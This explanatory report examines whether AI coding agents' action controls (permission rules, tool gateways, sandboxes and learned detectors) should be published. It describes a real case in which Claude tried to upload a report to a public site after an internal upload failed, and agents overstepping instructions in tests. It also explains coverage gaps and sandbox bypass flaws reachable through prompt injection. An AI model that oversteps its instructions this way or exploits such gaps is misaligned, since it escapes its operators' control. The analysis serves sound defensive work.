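# Publishing the code that controls what AI agents do: inspection, reuse and security risks

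## What an action control is, and what it means to publish one

An AI agent is an AI model set up to act through software tools as well as answer questions. It can edit files, run commands, query a database or send a message. The language model itself only takes in and produces text, and a surrounding program, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request and other instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. For Codex's shell tool, which runs commands, the arguments include the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit. The harness runs the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries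 the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final answer. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

An action control is a mechanism outside the model that acts between the model's request for an action and its execution. It can allow, block or limit the action, or refer it to a human. In *Agentao*, a harness with public code, the model proposes an action and the host program authorises it (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026). Written instructions to the model are a weak substitute for such a control. When Microsoft ran 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, against a setup that relied on safety instructions alone, it measured a policy violation rate of about 27%.

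A deployment's control layer consists of its action controls and their rules and settings. Companies differ in how much of this layer they make public. OpenAI publishes the Codex harness, while Amazon runs its checkpoint for agents as a service on its own cloud. Whether publication makes agents safer depends on what the layer contains and who benefits from reading it.

### One upload and four kinds of control

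Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to write a test report and share it with the team. The upload to the company's internal drive fails, and the agent's next tool call would send the report to a public file-sharing server. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar real case, in which Claude, Anthropic's model, tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after failing to upload it internally.

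The simplest control is a list of permission rules inside the harness. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a rule names a tool, sometimes with a pattern such as the opening words of a command, and assigns one of three outcomes: allow, ask or deny. Anthropic specifies that the harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. For the upload, the harness compares the rules with the tool's name and the text of the command. A matching deny rule blocks the command. If no rule matches, the harness in its manual mode shows the engineer the command and waits for an answer. If the engineer picks "don't ask again", the harness adds an allow rule to a settings file in the project, and similar commands then run without a prompt.

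The harness can also export a record of each decision. Anthropic says the record contains the tool's name, whether the call was accepted or rejected, and the source of the decision, such as a settings file or the user. According to Anthropic's monitoring guide, the more detailed traces leave out the tool's input unless the operator chooses to include it. With the default settings, an investigator could therefore learn that someone approved a shell command but not which file it sent.

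Permission rules of this sort check the text of a command, so the same program invoked in a different form may not match. Anthropic advises operators to use a sandbox where a restriction has to hold.

A gateway sits further out, on the connection between the harness and the servers that supply its tools. Many of those servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for offering tools to agents. MCP has no built-in point for checking a call against policy before it runs, but Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit and Amazon's AgentCore each add one. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts traffic between agents and tools and evaluates each request against policies kept outside the agent's own code. If the agent sends the report through an upload tool on such a server, the gateway receives the whole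 request, including the arguments and any content sent with them. It can allow or refuse the call, and some gateways can also hold it for approval. The gateway records the call in its own log, which the harness doesn't control. But if the agent runs a shell command that opens its own connection, the traffic bypasses the gateway, which can't check or log it.

A sandbox would catch that shell command. It is a boundary that the operating system enforces on a running program, regardless of how the command is written. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When it is on, Anthropic explains, a sandboxed command can reach the network only through a proxy, an intermediary program that compares the requested server's name with a list of allowed domains. If the server is not on the list, the command usually waits for a decision from the user or a classifier; under a stricter setting, the proxy refuses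 the connection. By default the proxy does not decrypt the traffic, so it can check the server's name but not the file's contents. The sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start, but not the agent's built-in file and web tools or any local tool servers.

OpenAI (2026) describes a similar arrangement for its staff's use of Codex. The network policy allows expected destinations, blocks a few named ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Codex can log user prompts, approval decisions and each connection that the proxy allows or denies, so a security team could trace the blocked upload to the request that led to it.

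A control's position therefore determines both how many of an agent's actions it can check and how much information it has about them. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's action can take effect and works out which of them each position covers. A plain gateway is certain to check one of the 15, a harness's permission system five, and a control in the kernel, the core of the operating system, 13. But the gateway has the full content of a request, while the kernel has only file paths and network addresses, without the tool or task they belong to. Most of these findings come from analysis rather than testing. The test runs exercised four of the 15 routes, and the one kernel-level product in the test evaluated only seven of 15 sample actions. Still, the basic point is hard to dispute, and it matters that most of the products the paper classifies occupy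 the positions with narrower coverage.

None of these controls can tell whether the engineer would mind. A list of trusted servers, for example, treats a confidential report the same as a harmless file. The learned detector, a trained model that judges whether an action is harmful, is meant to fill that gap. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the detector receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The designers removed the agent's own explanations so that the agent could not persuade the detector to make a bad decision. They also removed tool outputs, which can contain hostile instructions. A fast check, tuned to err towards blocking, runs on every action that reaches the detector. A slower check with written-out reasoning then runs on whatever the fast one flags. In the upload case, the detector can compare "share it with the team" with a command that sends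 the file to a public server. It blocked the real attempt, and the harness prompted the user for instructions. Anthropic has since added sending code or secrets outside the company to a category of actions that the detector should never approve, even if the user requests them.

Codex has a counterpart called Auto-review. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewing model receives a compact transcript that does include tool outputs, and it reviews only actions that need approval, chiefly those that would cross the sandbox boundary. It returns a decision with a reason, and Codex saves the transcript of the review on the user's machine. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration from OpenAI's internal use in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 went to review, and the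 reviewer rejected seven.

Detectors have error rates, unlike rules, which either match or don't. In Anthropic's March 2026 tests, the full pipeline blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, though there were only 52 such cases. The pipeline also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

Asking a person to approve the action is the obvious alternative, but it is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the detector blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so careful staff on real systems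 might stop more. Anthropic was also comparing its own product with the human approval it replaces.

### The parts of a control layer

"The control" consists of several parts, even for a single decision like the one about the engineer's report. An operator can publish some of these parts and keep the rest private.

| Part | What it is | In the upload example |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement engine | General code that intercepts an action and applies a policy to it | The code that catches the upload and compares it with the rules |
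| Policy | The rules of one particular operator | The list of trusted servers, with the internal drive on it |
| Detector weights and thresholds | The numbers that make up the trained model, and the score at which the engine blocks | The model that rates the upload as risky, and the cut-off |
| Tests | Sample actions with the correct decision for each | Harmless and harmful uploads for trying out the control |
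| Logs | Records of what the agent attempted and what happened | The entry showing the refused upload |
| Keys | Passwords, access tokens and signing keys | The credential for the internal drive |

Customers of Amazon's product write their policies in Cedar, a language that AWS developed and released as open source. The gateway that evaluates those policies is an Amazon service, and the policies belong to each customer. An outsider can therefore study exactly how a Cedar rule works without knowing which rules a given bank has written.

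A policy's effect also depends on the engine that evaluates it. Docker's *Permissions* describes a harness that has the same three kinds of rule as Claude Code but evaluates them in a different order: deny, then allow, then ask. If a policy has an ask rule for all uploads and an allow rule for uploads to the internal drive, an upload to that drive goes ahead under Docker's order but needs approval under Claude Code's. Someone who reads only the policy can't tell which will happen.

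Learned detectors can also be divided into a part that the vendor supplies and a part that the operator sets. Anthropic ships fixed instructions for its detector, with three slots where the operator specifies which places to trust, what to block and what to exempt. Any user can print the defaults, but the entries that a company adds describe its infrastructure. OpenAI keeps the default policy for Auto-review in the public Codex repository and lets enterprises replace part of it with their own text. The threshold can also be separate from the detector. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes an AgentCore setup in which the detector returns a score between 0 and 1 and the operator's policy sets the score that counts as too high.

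Tests that check an engine's logic may be the easiest part to publish, but publishing a detector's tests can make them less useful, because its maker can tune the detector to any test the maker has seen. When the safety company Apollo Research attacked Claude Code's detector, it gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks and withheld another. Anthropic strengthened the detector against the attacks it knew, and Apollo then tested it on the withheld set. This test could show whether the improvement carried over only because Anthropic never had that set. The detector caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed.

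Logs and keys are the least likely to be released. Logs can contain users' prompts and the names of files and servers, and an attacker with a valid key may not need to defeat the control.

### Degrees of openness

A developer can also open the same part to different degrees. The least demanding option is to publish a written specification. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code explains the order of the rules, how patterns match and where text matching falls short, in enough detail for a reader to predict many decisions without reading the source code. Attackers can get some information from this documentation, but so can operators, who have to choose between a rule and a sandbox.

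Readable source code is more informative than documentation because it shows what a program does rather than what its developers believe it does. A company can still post code under terms that forbid others to change it or build on it. An open licence permits both, and "open release" here means publication under such a licence. Several harnesses now have open licences. The newsletter rickhigh lists Codex and SpaceXAI's Grok Build under Apache 2.0 and DeepSeek's harness under the MIT licence. Both licences permit modification and commercial use.

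Some projects also develop in public. Bolin points readers to the discussions and proposed changes in the Codex repository, which record many design decisions. Outsiders can learn why a check exists, which is rarely clear from the finished file. They can also learn of a weakness while its repair is still under discussion.

Under auditor-only access, the developer chooses outsiders and gives them access on agreed terms. Apollo's two-week engagement with Anthropic resembles this, although Anthropic's account describes attacks and re-tests and does not mention Apollo reading the code. Auditors may see less than the public would see in an open repository, or much more, such as a customer's real policies and logs. The public receives only the auditors' conclusion, if anyone publishes it.

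Code can also become readable through a leak, without the owner's consent. A leak gives an attacker much the same text as a deliberate release would, but it gives a defender no licence to reuse the code, and the leaked copy may be out of date within weeks, with nobody maintaining it. Counting leaks as a form of openness is awkward, but they are included here because a developer deciding whether to publish has to consider that code kept secret may leak anyway.

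### Open controls and open models

Arguments about "open" AI are mostly about model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it on their own machines, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the weights back. Publishing an action control, by contrast, doesn't give strangers control of the copy that a company runs. A stranger who downloads a sandbox and deletes its network check disables the check only on their own computer. The engineer's company still runs its own copy, with its own list of servers, so the upload still fails. Publication may help the stranger look for a fault in the company's copy, which is a real concern.

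An agent's model can also be open or closed regardless of whether its controls are. Claude is a closed model, but the sandbox around its shell commands uses a runtime that Anthropic publishes as open source. Codex normally pairs an open harness with OpenAI's closed models, though Bolin notes that it works with any service that offers a compatible interface. A company can also do the reverse by building an agent on an open-weight model and sending its tool calls through Amazon's managed gateway, which the public cannot examine.

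A learned detector is both a control and a model, so the debates about open controls and open weights overlap when a developer releases a detector's weights, as OpenAI did with the gpt-oss-safeguard family. Auto-review is a more confusing case. Trębacz and colleagues describe it as open source, and its code and default policy are public. But at release, the model that reads the policy and makes the decision was GPT-5.4 Thinking, whose weights are not public. An outsider can check what the reviewer is told to block but can't tell from the code alone whether it will block the engineer's upload.

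### Three claims about publication

People who favour publishing controls usually start by arguing that inspection makes them safer, because more readers will find more faults for the developer to fix. Trębacz and colleagues appeal to this argument when they write that useful oversight for agents will require "community scrutiny" along with adversarial testing and real deployments. The argument holds only if competent outsiders read the code, which is far from certain for a large repository that changes daily. They must also report the faults to someone who will fix them, and the fixes must reach the machines where agents are running. Finally, the published code must be the code in use.

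Another argument for publishing is that others can reuse the code. Building a sandbox or a gateway takes specialist skill, and a small company that would otherwise run its agent with no boundary can adopt an existing one. DeepSeek makes this argument for its harness, in which sandboxes, tools and models are interchangeable plugins, and refers to "reusable and composable" infrastructure. Adopters can benefit even if nobody finds a fault in the code, but they have to configure it sensibly and keep it up to date. The code also has to be good, because every adopter inherits its mistakes.

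The counterargument to both is that publication helps attackers, an effect called exposure. An attacker who can read the engine, the policy or the detector's instructions can look for gaps in private. Trębacz and colleagues found in their own testing that one detector, Auto-review, could sometimes be misled into approving commands. Live systems limit trial and error somewhat. OpenAI's Codex, for example, aborts a turn after three refusals in a row, but no such limit applies to a copy on the attacker's own machine. How much that matters depends on what the attacker could have learned anyway from the documentation or ordinary use, and on whether the published part is the one that decides the case. In the example of the engineer's report, an attacker could learn from the sandbox code that a list of trusted servers exists, but not which servers are on it.

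## Whether outsiders find and fix faults in published controls

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* announced the sandbox runtime, the open-source code behind Claude Code's sandbox. The company said it made the code open source to help other teams build safer agents. It later gave a second reason in *How we contain Claude across products*, writing that it opened the runtime "so the boundary is auditable".

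Publishing the code for a control makes it safer only if the code reveals faults that outside testing would miss, competent people read it, they report what they find, and the fixes reach users. If each of these four steps worked for 80% of the faults that reached it, only about 41% of all faults would be fixed on users' machines. Nobody knows the real rates, but the runtime's first seven months give some idea of where the process fails.

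### What source code reveals that testing doesn't

A tester without the source can only try actions and watch what happens. If a control blocks 50 test actions, the tester still can't be sure it would block a 51st that takes effect by a different route. Someone with the source can look for code that intercepts actions taking that route. If there is none, the control can't check the action.

The guardscope framework of Toyoda and colleagues provides a procedure for this kind of reading. An analyst checks a control's source code against a checklist of the 15 routes. For each route, the checklist states what the control would have to intercept and which code counts as evidence. The analyst then gives a verdict (checkable, not checkable, conditional or uncertain) and cites the files that support it.

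The framework then tests the predictions on a running system. A program feeds the harness a fixed script of 15 actions, with no language model involved, so every run is the same. Before the measurement starts, the program issues one action that the policy must refuse, and continues only if the control refuses it and logs the refusal. A separate sensor records the machine's kernel activity throughout.

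Toyoda and colleagues verify the control's own log against the kernel's record. An action counts as checked if the control evaluated it, and as bypassed if it took effect without being evaluated. It counts as prevented if something outside the policy, such as a network block, stopped it.

They ran the script at eight placements drawn from products in use. The main test harness was Pi. The last column below gives the number of routes that each placement is certain to check, according to their analysis.

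| Placement | Control in the test runs | Routes checked, of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| No control | None | 0 |
| Gateway for tool servers reached over HTTP | Microsoft's toolkit; agentgateway | 1 |
| The same gateway, with direct outgoing connections blocked | Microsoft's toolkit | 1 |
| The same again, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | Microsoft's toolkit | 3 |
| The harness's own permission rules | Pi's permission rules | 5 |
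| Permission rules plus a gateway | Pi's permission rules; Microsoft's toolkit | 5 |
| Policy engine inside the harness | Pi's policy engine | 5 |
| Operating-system kernel | ActPlane | 13 |

Two of the script's four routes carry tool calls to servers. On all four, the runs matched the analysis at every placement outside the kernel. Coverage depended on where the control sat. A simple gateway gave the same counts with a second harness, OpenClaw, as with Pi. Putting a gateway in front of the harness's permission rules gave the operator more detail about some requests but controlled no additional routes. That combination checked seven of the 15 actions. In every run, the other eight took effect without any policy evaluation.

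ActPlane, the kernel-level product, also checked seven actions, none of them tool calls. The two sets don't overlap, so together the controls would have covered 14 of the 15. An operator choosing products could use that information and would struggle to get it from marketing pages.

The ActPlane result also shows why reading code can't replace testing it. A control in the kernel could in principle check both tool-call routes in the script, but ActPlane attaches to only some kernel events and evaluated no tool calls. Toyoda and colleagues regard this as consistent with their analysis, which sets an upper limit on what a control in that position could check. A stricter reader would say the prediction failed for the one product tested.

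A larger limit is that an action counts as checked if the control had a chance to evaluate it, so a gateway that received every request and approved them all would get a perfect score. The experiment also didn't compare reviewers who had the source code with reviewers who lacked it, so it supports the premise only indirectly: source code lets an outsider make specific predictions, including about routes nobody has tried.

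Outsiders could examine some closed products in much the same way. The kernel sensor doesn't need the source, because it runs beneath the product and records what the machine does. Claude Code runs on the user's own computer and can export its decisions, so a tester could compare those decisions with the sensor's record if there were a way to feed Claude Code a fixed script. Without the source, the tester couldn't predict what would happen on routes outside the script. Toyoda and colleagues classified Claude Code's permission modes from documentation alone.

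They did the same for two Microsoft cloud services, where the obstacle is greater because an outsider can't install a sensor on Microsoft's servers. Results for a hosted service may also go out of date without warning. Anthropic makes this point about tools, saying that users can read a locally installed tool and stay on one version, whereas a remote tool can change its behaviour after they have approved it.

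Closed code doesn't stop outsiders from finding faults. Radical Notion's *Anthropics claude-code Vulnerabilities* counts 34 published CVE records (entries in a shared public catalogue of security flaws) for Claude Code since 2025. Several outside reports to Anthropic concerned code that ran before the user had agreed to trust a project folder. Thirty-four records is a lot for a product whose source Anthropic never meant to release, though a patient researcher can work through some of the scrambled code it ships to users.

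Some faults also don't show up as errors in the code. An outsider reported a way to get files out of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, even though the sandbox worked as specified. Someone reading the sandbox's original filter would have found that it worked, because the mistake was an assumption about what a trusted destination could safely receive. Anthropic fixed the fault by adding a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own credentials.

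### How many people read it

Anthropic released the sandbox runtime on 20 October 2025, according to Jimmy Song's *Sandbox Runtime*, an entry in a directory of open-source projects. It was an obvious target for review because it was new security code from a prominent company, published under a permissive licence and used in a popular product.

The first known fault came to light within about a month. Listing no allowed domains was the strictest network setting and should have blocked all outgoing traffic, but the sandbox allowed all of it, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*.

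A user of the code-hosting site GitHub, bendrucker, reported this empty-list flaw. Aonan Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs, says he found it independently a few days later while auditing the runtime's source, then confirmed it in Claude Code. Lyons (2026), in *Even Claude agrees*, writes that Guan found and reported both of the runtime's flaws, but SecurityWeek attributes the empty-list flaw to a different researcher. Anthropic thanks only bendrucker in its official notice, which GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) reproduces.

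Two outsiders looked at the code and both found the flaw, which is what publication is meant to allow. But finding it didn't require the source, because anyone who set an empty list and tried to open a connection would have noticed it.

A subtler flaw lasted much longer. The filter that compares a requested server's name with the operator's list could let sandboxed code reach a server that wasn't on the list. The flaw affected operators whose lists contained a wildcard, an entry that allows every address under a domain. To exploit it, an attacker would first need influence over what ran in the sandbox, for example through prompt injection, which means planting hostile instructions in material the agent reads.

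Guan dates this server-name flaw to the original release. Anthropic published a fix 158 days later, on 27 March 2026, and told SecurityWeek that its own security team had found the problem. Guan, who had audited the same repository in November 2025, reported the flaw on 3 April, a week after the fix.

The code had many users in the meantime. About half a year after the first release, Ecosyste.ms' *@anthropic-ai/sandbox-runtime* recorded 342,507 downloads in a month. The project also had 3,599 stars (GitHub bookmarks) and 238 forks (copies of the repository made by other users). None of these numbers measures how many people reviewed the code. Automated systems can download the same package many times a day, and adding a star takes one click. A fork may be the start of careful work on the code, or nobody may ever open it.

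A few sources suggest that some outsiders have read the code more closely. Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, a technical guide that uses the runtime as its reference, mentions an "audited release" and assesses Windows support separately. PyPI's *Sandbox Runtime (Python)* describes a Python port of Anthropic's code. Its developer had to follow the original closely, but could have copied a fault without noticing it.

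Together with bendrucker and Guan, that makes a handful of people or projects, compared with hundreds of thousands of downloads. The real number of readers must be higher, since people who read code and find nothing seldom say so. But interest in a tool is a poor guide to how closely people examine it. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI tools, wrote at the end of May, seven months after the runtime's release, that it was now mature enough to "give it a proper go". If people who follow the field closely wait that long, ordinary users probably rely on a review they assume somebody else has done.

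Outsiders didn't find this serious flaw before the company did, even though the code had been public for five months, came from a well-known developer and was heavily used. They may not have read the code, or they may have read it and missed the flaw. One project can't show how often this happens.

A defender of inspection could reply that five months is too short, and Anthropic's experience with older components seems to support this. Anthropic reports that gVisor and seccomp, two established open-source tools for isolating programs, have been dependable, while a proxy it built itself failed. It concludes that the weakest layer is often the one a company builds itself. But Anthropic also found the hypervisors that run its virtual machines dependable, and these come from Apple and Microsoft and are closed source. Years of use and of attacks by capable adversaries could explain why both the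 open and the closed tools are dependable, and a new control has had neither, whatever its licence.

AI models may change how many readers are available to inspect published code. Toyoda and colleagues used agents built on three companies' models for much of their source analysis, and humans checked the results. Guan also showed Claude the server-name flaw, and according to Lyons it replied, "This is a real bypass of the network sandbox filter." That is weak evidence that Claude is good at finding flaws, because confirming a fault someone points out is much easier than discovering it.

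AI models can read code at low cost, which makes it more likely that someone will examine a public file. But a developer can get part of that benefit without publishing, by running the same models on private code, and attackers can run them on whatever is public. The low cost of AI review therefore doesn't clearly favour publication.

### Whether readers report what they find

Outsiders reported both of the runtime's flaws to Anthropic, through different channels. By Guan's dates, Bendrucker raised the empty-list flaw on the project's public GitHub page on 18 November 2025, six days before the library had a fix. Anyone who followed the page could have learned of the flaw in the meantime. Guan reported privately through HackerOne, a service that companies use to receive reports of flaws and pay rewards for them. A private report gives the developer time to prepare a fix, but users have no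 warning until the developer chooses to give one.

The terms of a reward programme affect what people report. Anthropic closed Guan's April report as a duplicate of an internal finding, and reward programmes generally pay only for the first report of a flaw. That rule is reasonable, but an outsider may do weeks of work and earn nothing.

A reporting programme can also exclude whole classes of fault. In the forum thread *Claude Code CVE-2026-39861*, which Armor1AI started, a commenter claimed to have found the flaw in August 2025, when Anthropic's disclosure policy excluded that class of problem. The commenter quoted the exclusion. Anthropic published a notice about the flaw in April 2026 and thanked a different person for the report. The commenter's claim is hard to verify. If it is accurate, a competent user knew of the weakness about eight months before the company announced it. That user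 found it while the code was closed, so a wider reporting policy might have helped more than publishing the code.

Attackers can also read published controls and exploit faults without reporting them. The OECD AI incident monitor's entry *Claude Code AI Sandbox Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Developer Data* (2026) mentions no confirmed exploitation of the runtime's flaws. Radical Notion finds that none of Claude Code's 34 vulnerability records appears in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, although public attack code exists for three.

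This is mildly reassuring, but theft of this kind can be hard to detect. Anthropic warns that when hostile content tricks an agent into sending data out, the log may show only a successful, authorised request. An organisation that lost a password through the sandbox might never connect the loss with a flaw it hadn't heard of.

### From the fix to the user

Anthropic repaired flaws quickly once it knew about them. Guan says he reported the empty-list flaw on 21 November, and Anthropic fixed the library three days later, in version 0.0.16. It then updated Claude Code on 26 November. For the server-name flaw, the Claude Code release that Anthropic says contained the fix came four days after the public change to the library. These cases give little support to the worry that maintainers ignore outsiders' reports.

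Telling users was slower and less complete. Users are usually told through an advisory, a public notice that names the affected versions of a program and the first safe one. CIRCL's *GHSA-9gqj-5w7c-vx47* (2025) shows that the advisory for the empty-list flaw appeared in GitHub's database on 4 December. Guan gives 2 December, which may refer to an earlier stage of the same process. On either date, the fix had been public for more than a week.

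The notice then spread without further effort from Anthropic. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists it under the same date in *CVE-2025-66479* (2025). GitLab, another code-hosting company, offers a scanner that uses such notices to warn developers when a project depends on a vulnerable version.

But the notice covered only the library. Lyons reports that Guan asked for a separate CVE number for Claude Code and Anthropic refused because "The root cause is in the library". That describes the code accurately, but it doesn't help a team that uses Claude Code and has never heard of the library inside it. According to Guan, the release notes for the updated Claude Code listed a change to the proxy, with no mention of security. A team that had relied on an empty list for five weeks had no obvious way to learn that its agent had been able to contact any server.

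The severity scores were not alarming either. INCIBE gives 1.8 out of 10, and GitLab, using an older version of the scale, gives 2.3. Guan thinks these scores understate the risk to people who depended on the setting. An understated score matters because a busy security team will usually deal with the high scores first.

Anthropic issued no advisory for the server-name flaw. GitLab's package page, *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*, lists only the notice for the empty-list flaw. A developer who followed that notice in December and upgraded to version 0.0.16 would still have had the server-name flaw, according to Guan's dates. A scanner that relies on published advisories would not have flagged that version, even after Anthropic fixed the flaw in a later release.

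The lack of a notice also left the first fixed version in dispute. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Claude Code 2.1.88, released on 31 March, contained the fix. According to VPN Central's *Claude Code sandbox bypass could expose credentials and source code*, Guan lists versions 2.0.24 through 2.1.89 as affected and 2.1.90 as the first safe one.

Part of the confusion may come from an unrelated accident. Version 2.1.88 exposed Claude Code's own source, and *Inside Claude Code* reports that Anthropic promptly withdrew the release from npm, the registry that distributes the package. Some users may therefore never have been able to install the version that Anthropic names. This doesn't explain why Guan lists 2.1.89 as affected, since a later release would normally keep an earlier fix. Guan has told Lyons that he doesn't dispute Anthropic's timeline, so his range may just be cautious. Versions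 2.1.90 and later are safe by both Anthropic's account and Guan's. An advisory naming the first fixed version would have settled the question.

Guan objects more to this silence than to the flaw. He accepts that vendors can reasonably differ on whether to request CVE numbers, but told Lyons that "the advisory is a must". He also argued, "Shipping a sandbox with a hole is worse than not shipping one", because people with a broken sandbox believe they have a boundary.

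That argument goes a little too far for the server-name flaw, because the filter still blocked ordinary connections to unlisted servers and so would have stopped an agent that merely made a mistake. It fits the empty-list flaw much better. The argument is also stronger because sandboxing replaces some permission prompts. Anthropic found that it cut them by 84% in its own use. Developers who see fewer prompts have fewer chances to notice something odd, so they have less protection left if the sandbox fails.

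Anthropic answered that it had found and fixed the flaw before Guan's report arrived, and that the fix was a public commit, a recorded change to the code. "Anyone can view" it, a spokesperson told Lyons. This is true, but most users of a coding agent don't follow individual changes to one of its libraries, so few of the people who needed the information were likely to see it. People searching for weaknesses have good reason to read commits, because the old lines appear beside the new ones and point to what was wrong.

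The fix was visible from 27 March, but Guan didn't publish his account until 20 May. During those 54 days, an attacker who watched the repository could have known more about the flaw than a user who read every release note. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cybersecurity team, warned its readers on 21 May in *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* (2026), which was based on press coverage.

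Saying little about a fault can protect users, since notices also inform attackers, but it works best when the repair stays private until users have it. Anthropic published the repair four days before the product update, so anyone following the repository could already see it. Many copies of Claude Code update themselves, so most users may have been safe within days without a notice. After the repair was public, staying silent mainly kept the information from users who update by hand and from developers who had built on the library.

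The open release was meant to help those developers. The maintainer of the Python version, for example, has to work out which of Anthropic's changes matter for security. The runtime had gone through 45 versions in about six months, and a security fix looks much like any other change unless a notice identifies it.

Anthropic has issued security notices for Claude Code itself. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) records one from February for another sandbox flaw. In the April notice for CVE-2026-39861, also on GitLab, Anthropic said users with automatic updates already had the fix, advised others to update, and thanked the outside reporter. A similar notice would have addressed most of Guan's complaint.

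It is unclear why the server-name flaw was treated differently. Anthropic may publish notices for flaws that outsiders report and tend not to for those its own staff find, but a few cases aren't enough to establish this. If that is the practice, it makes little sense from a user's point of view, because the risk is the same whoever found the flaw.

Because the repository was public, Anthropic could cite a dated change as evidence that its fix came before Guan's report, and others could look it up. If the code had been closed, the public would have had to take the company's word for the date of the fix.

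## Whether secrecy protects a control: the principle and the formal models

If few outsiders read a control's published code, publication does little to improve the control, and one of those readers may be an attacker. This is the exposure argument for keeping controls secret. It assumes that attackers learn something useful from source code, that they could not learn as much without it, and that they gain more from it than defenders do. The argument fails if any of these assumptions is false.

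Evidence suggests that attackers learn from what others publish. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared attacks on fully disclosed software flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed through limited channels. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster, reach more of the possible targets and carry a higher risk of occurring in the first place. But those attackers had a description of the flaw, whereas someone reading a control's source code has to find the flaw first. The result therefore applies more closely to a visible repair, such as Anthropic's public commit for the server-name flaw, than to the original release of the code.

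Outsiders found flaws in Claude Code without official access to its source, so secrecy slows the search for flaws but doesn't prevent it. It slows both attackers and the people who would report what they found. It is hard to say which side this helps more, and people often answer by quoting a rule about ciphers that is more than a century old.

### A design that can fall into enemy hands

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use in the field. The second is that the system must not require secrecy, so that the enemy can get hold of it without causing trouble. This requirement applies to the physical parts of the system, such as tables, codebooks and machines. Correspondents should still keep the key secret and be able to change it at will.

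Kerckhoffs thought the risk of accidental loss was enough to condemn a secret system, without suspecting anyone of treachery. If a whole army uses a system, many people carry its parts, and any of them could lose those parts in any engagement. He also mentions a Spaniard who stole the French general Suchet's cipher and used it to help his countrymen retake two towns. His rule was for a system that commanders would use indefinitely and could not change whenever they liked. He thought many ingenious schemes would do for a few people exchanging letters for a short time.

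The second requirement is therefore a test of the design. A cipher passes if it would still protect messages after the enemy had studied it, and an army whose cipher passes could still lock its machines away. Kerckhoffs went further when he advised the French war ministry to adopt only a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy if they wished. He expected the benefit to come from better-trained officers, who would make fewer of the mistakes that give away a key. He didn't claim that foreign readers would help to repair the cipher.

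Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the idea to computers in 1975 in a list of design principles, which Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles* for a university course on computer security. Their open design principle is "The design should not be secret." Protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard, rather than on attackers' ignorance. Reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and sceptical users can check that it is adequate. Saltzer and Schroeder added that keeping a widely distributed system secret is unrealistic.

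People who quote the principle tend to leave out its footnote, in which Saltzer and Schroeder reported a disagreement without rebutting it. Some specialists, especially those used to military security, accepted that protection must not depend on ignorance but would still have kept a sound design secret. They thought secrecy could make breaking in significantly harder and, above all, increase the risk of getting caught. An attacker who can't study a mechanism in private has to experiment on the real one, where failed attempts may leave traces.

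Both principles therefore rule out a control that works only while nobody understands it. Neither shows that hiding a sound control weakens it or that publishing one strengthens it. Both also assume a clear division between the design and the key. An agent's enforcement engine is part of the design and an access token is a key, but an operator's list of trusted servers is harder to classify.

Saltzer and Schroeder also observed that mistakes in a protection mechanism don't show up in normal use, because normal users don't attempt forbidden things. An agent that never tried to contact an outside server would never have revealed the sandbox runtime's empty-list flaw. They concluded that the design must be small enough to inspect line by line and that someone has to do the inspection, though that person could be an employee.

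### When openness helps both sides equally

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that making flaws easier or harder to find affects attackers and defenders equally. His later paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, derives this result from the mathematics engineers use to predict how software improves with testing.

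The derivation starts with a program that has many flaws, some much easier to hit than others. If tests hit flaw i at a rate E_i, the probability that the flaw is still undetected after t hours of random testing is e^(−E_i·t). Testers remove the easy flaws early, and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. Adding up the remaining flaws gives, over a wide range of t, an approximate failure rate of

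E ≈ K/t

where K depends on the quality of the original code. With K set to 1, a program that has had 10,000 hours of testing fails about once every 10,000 hours.

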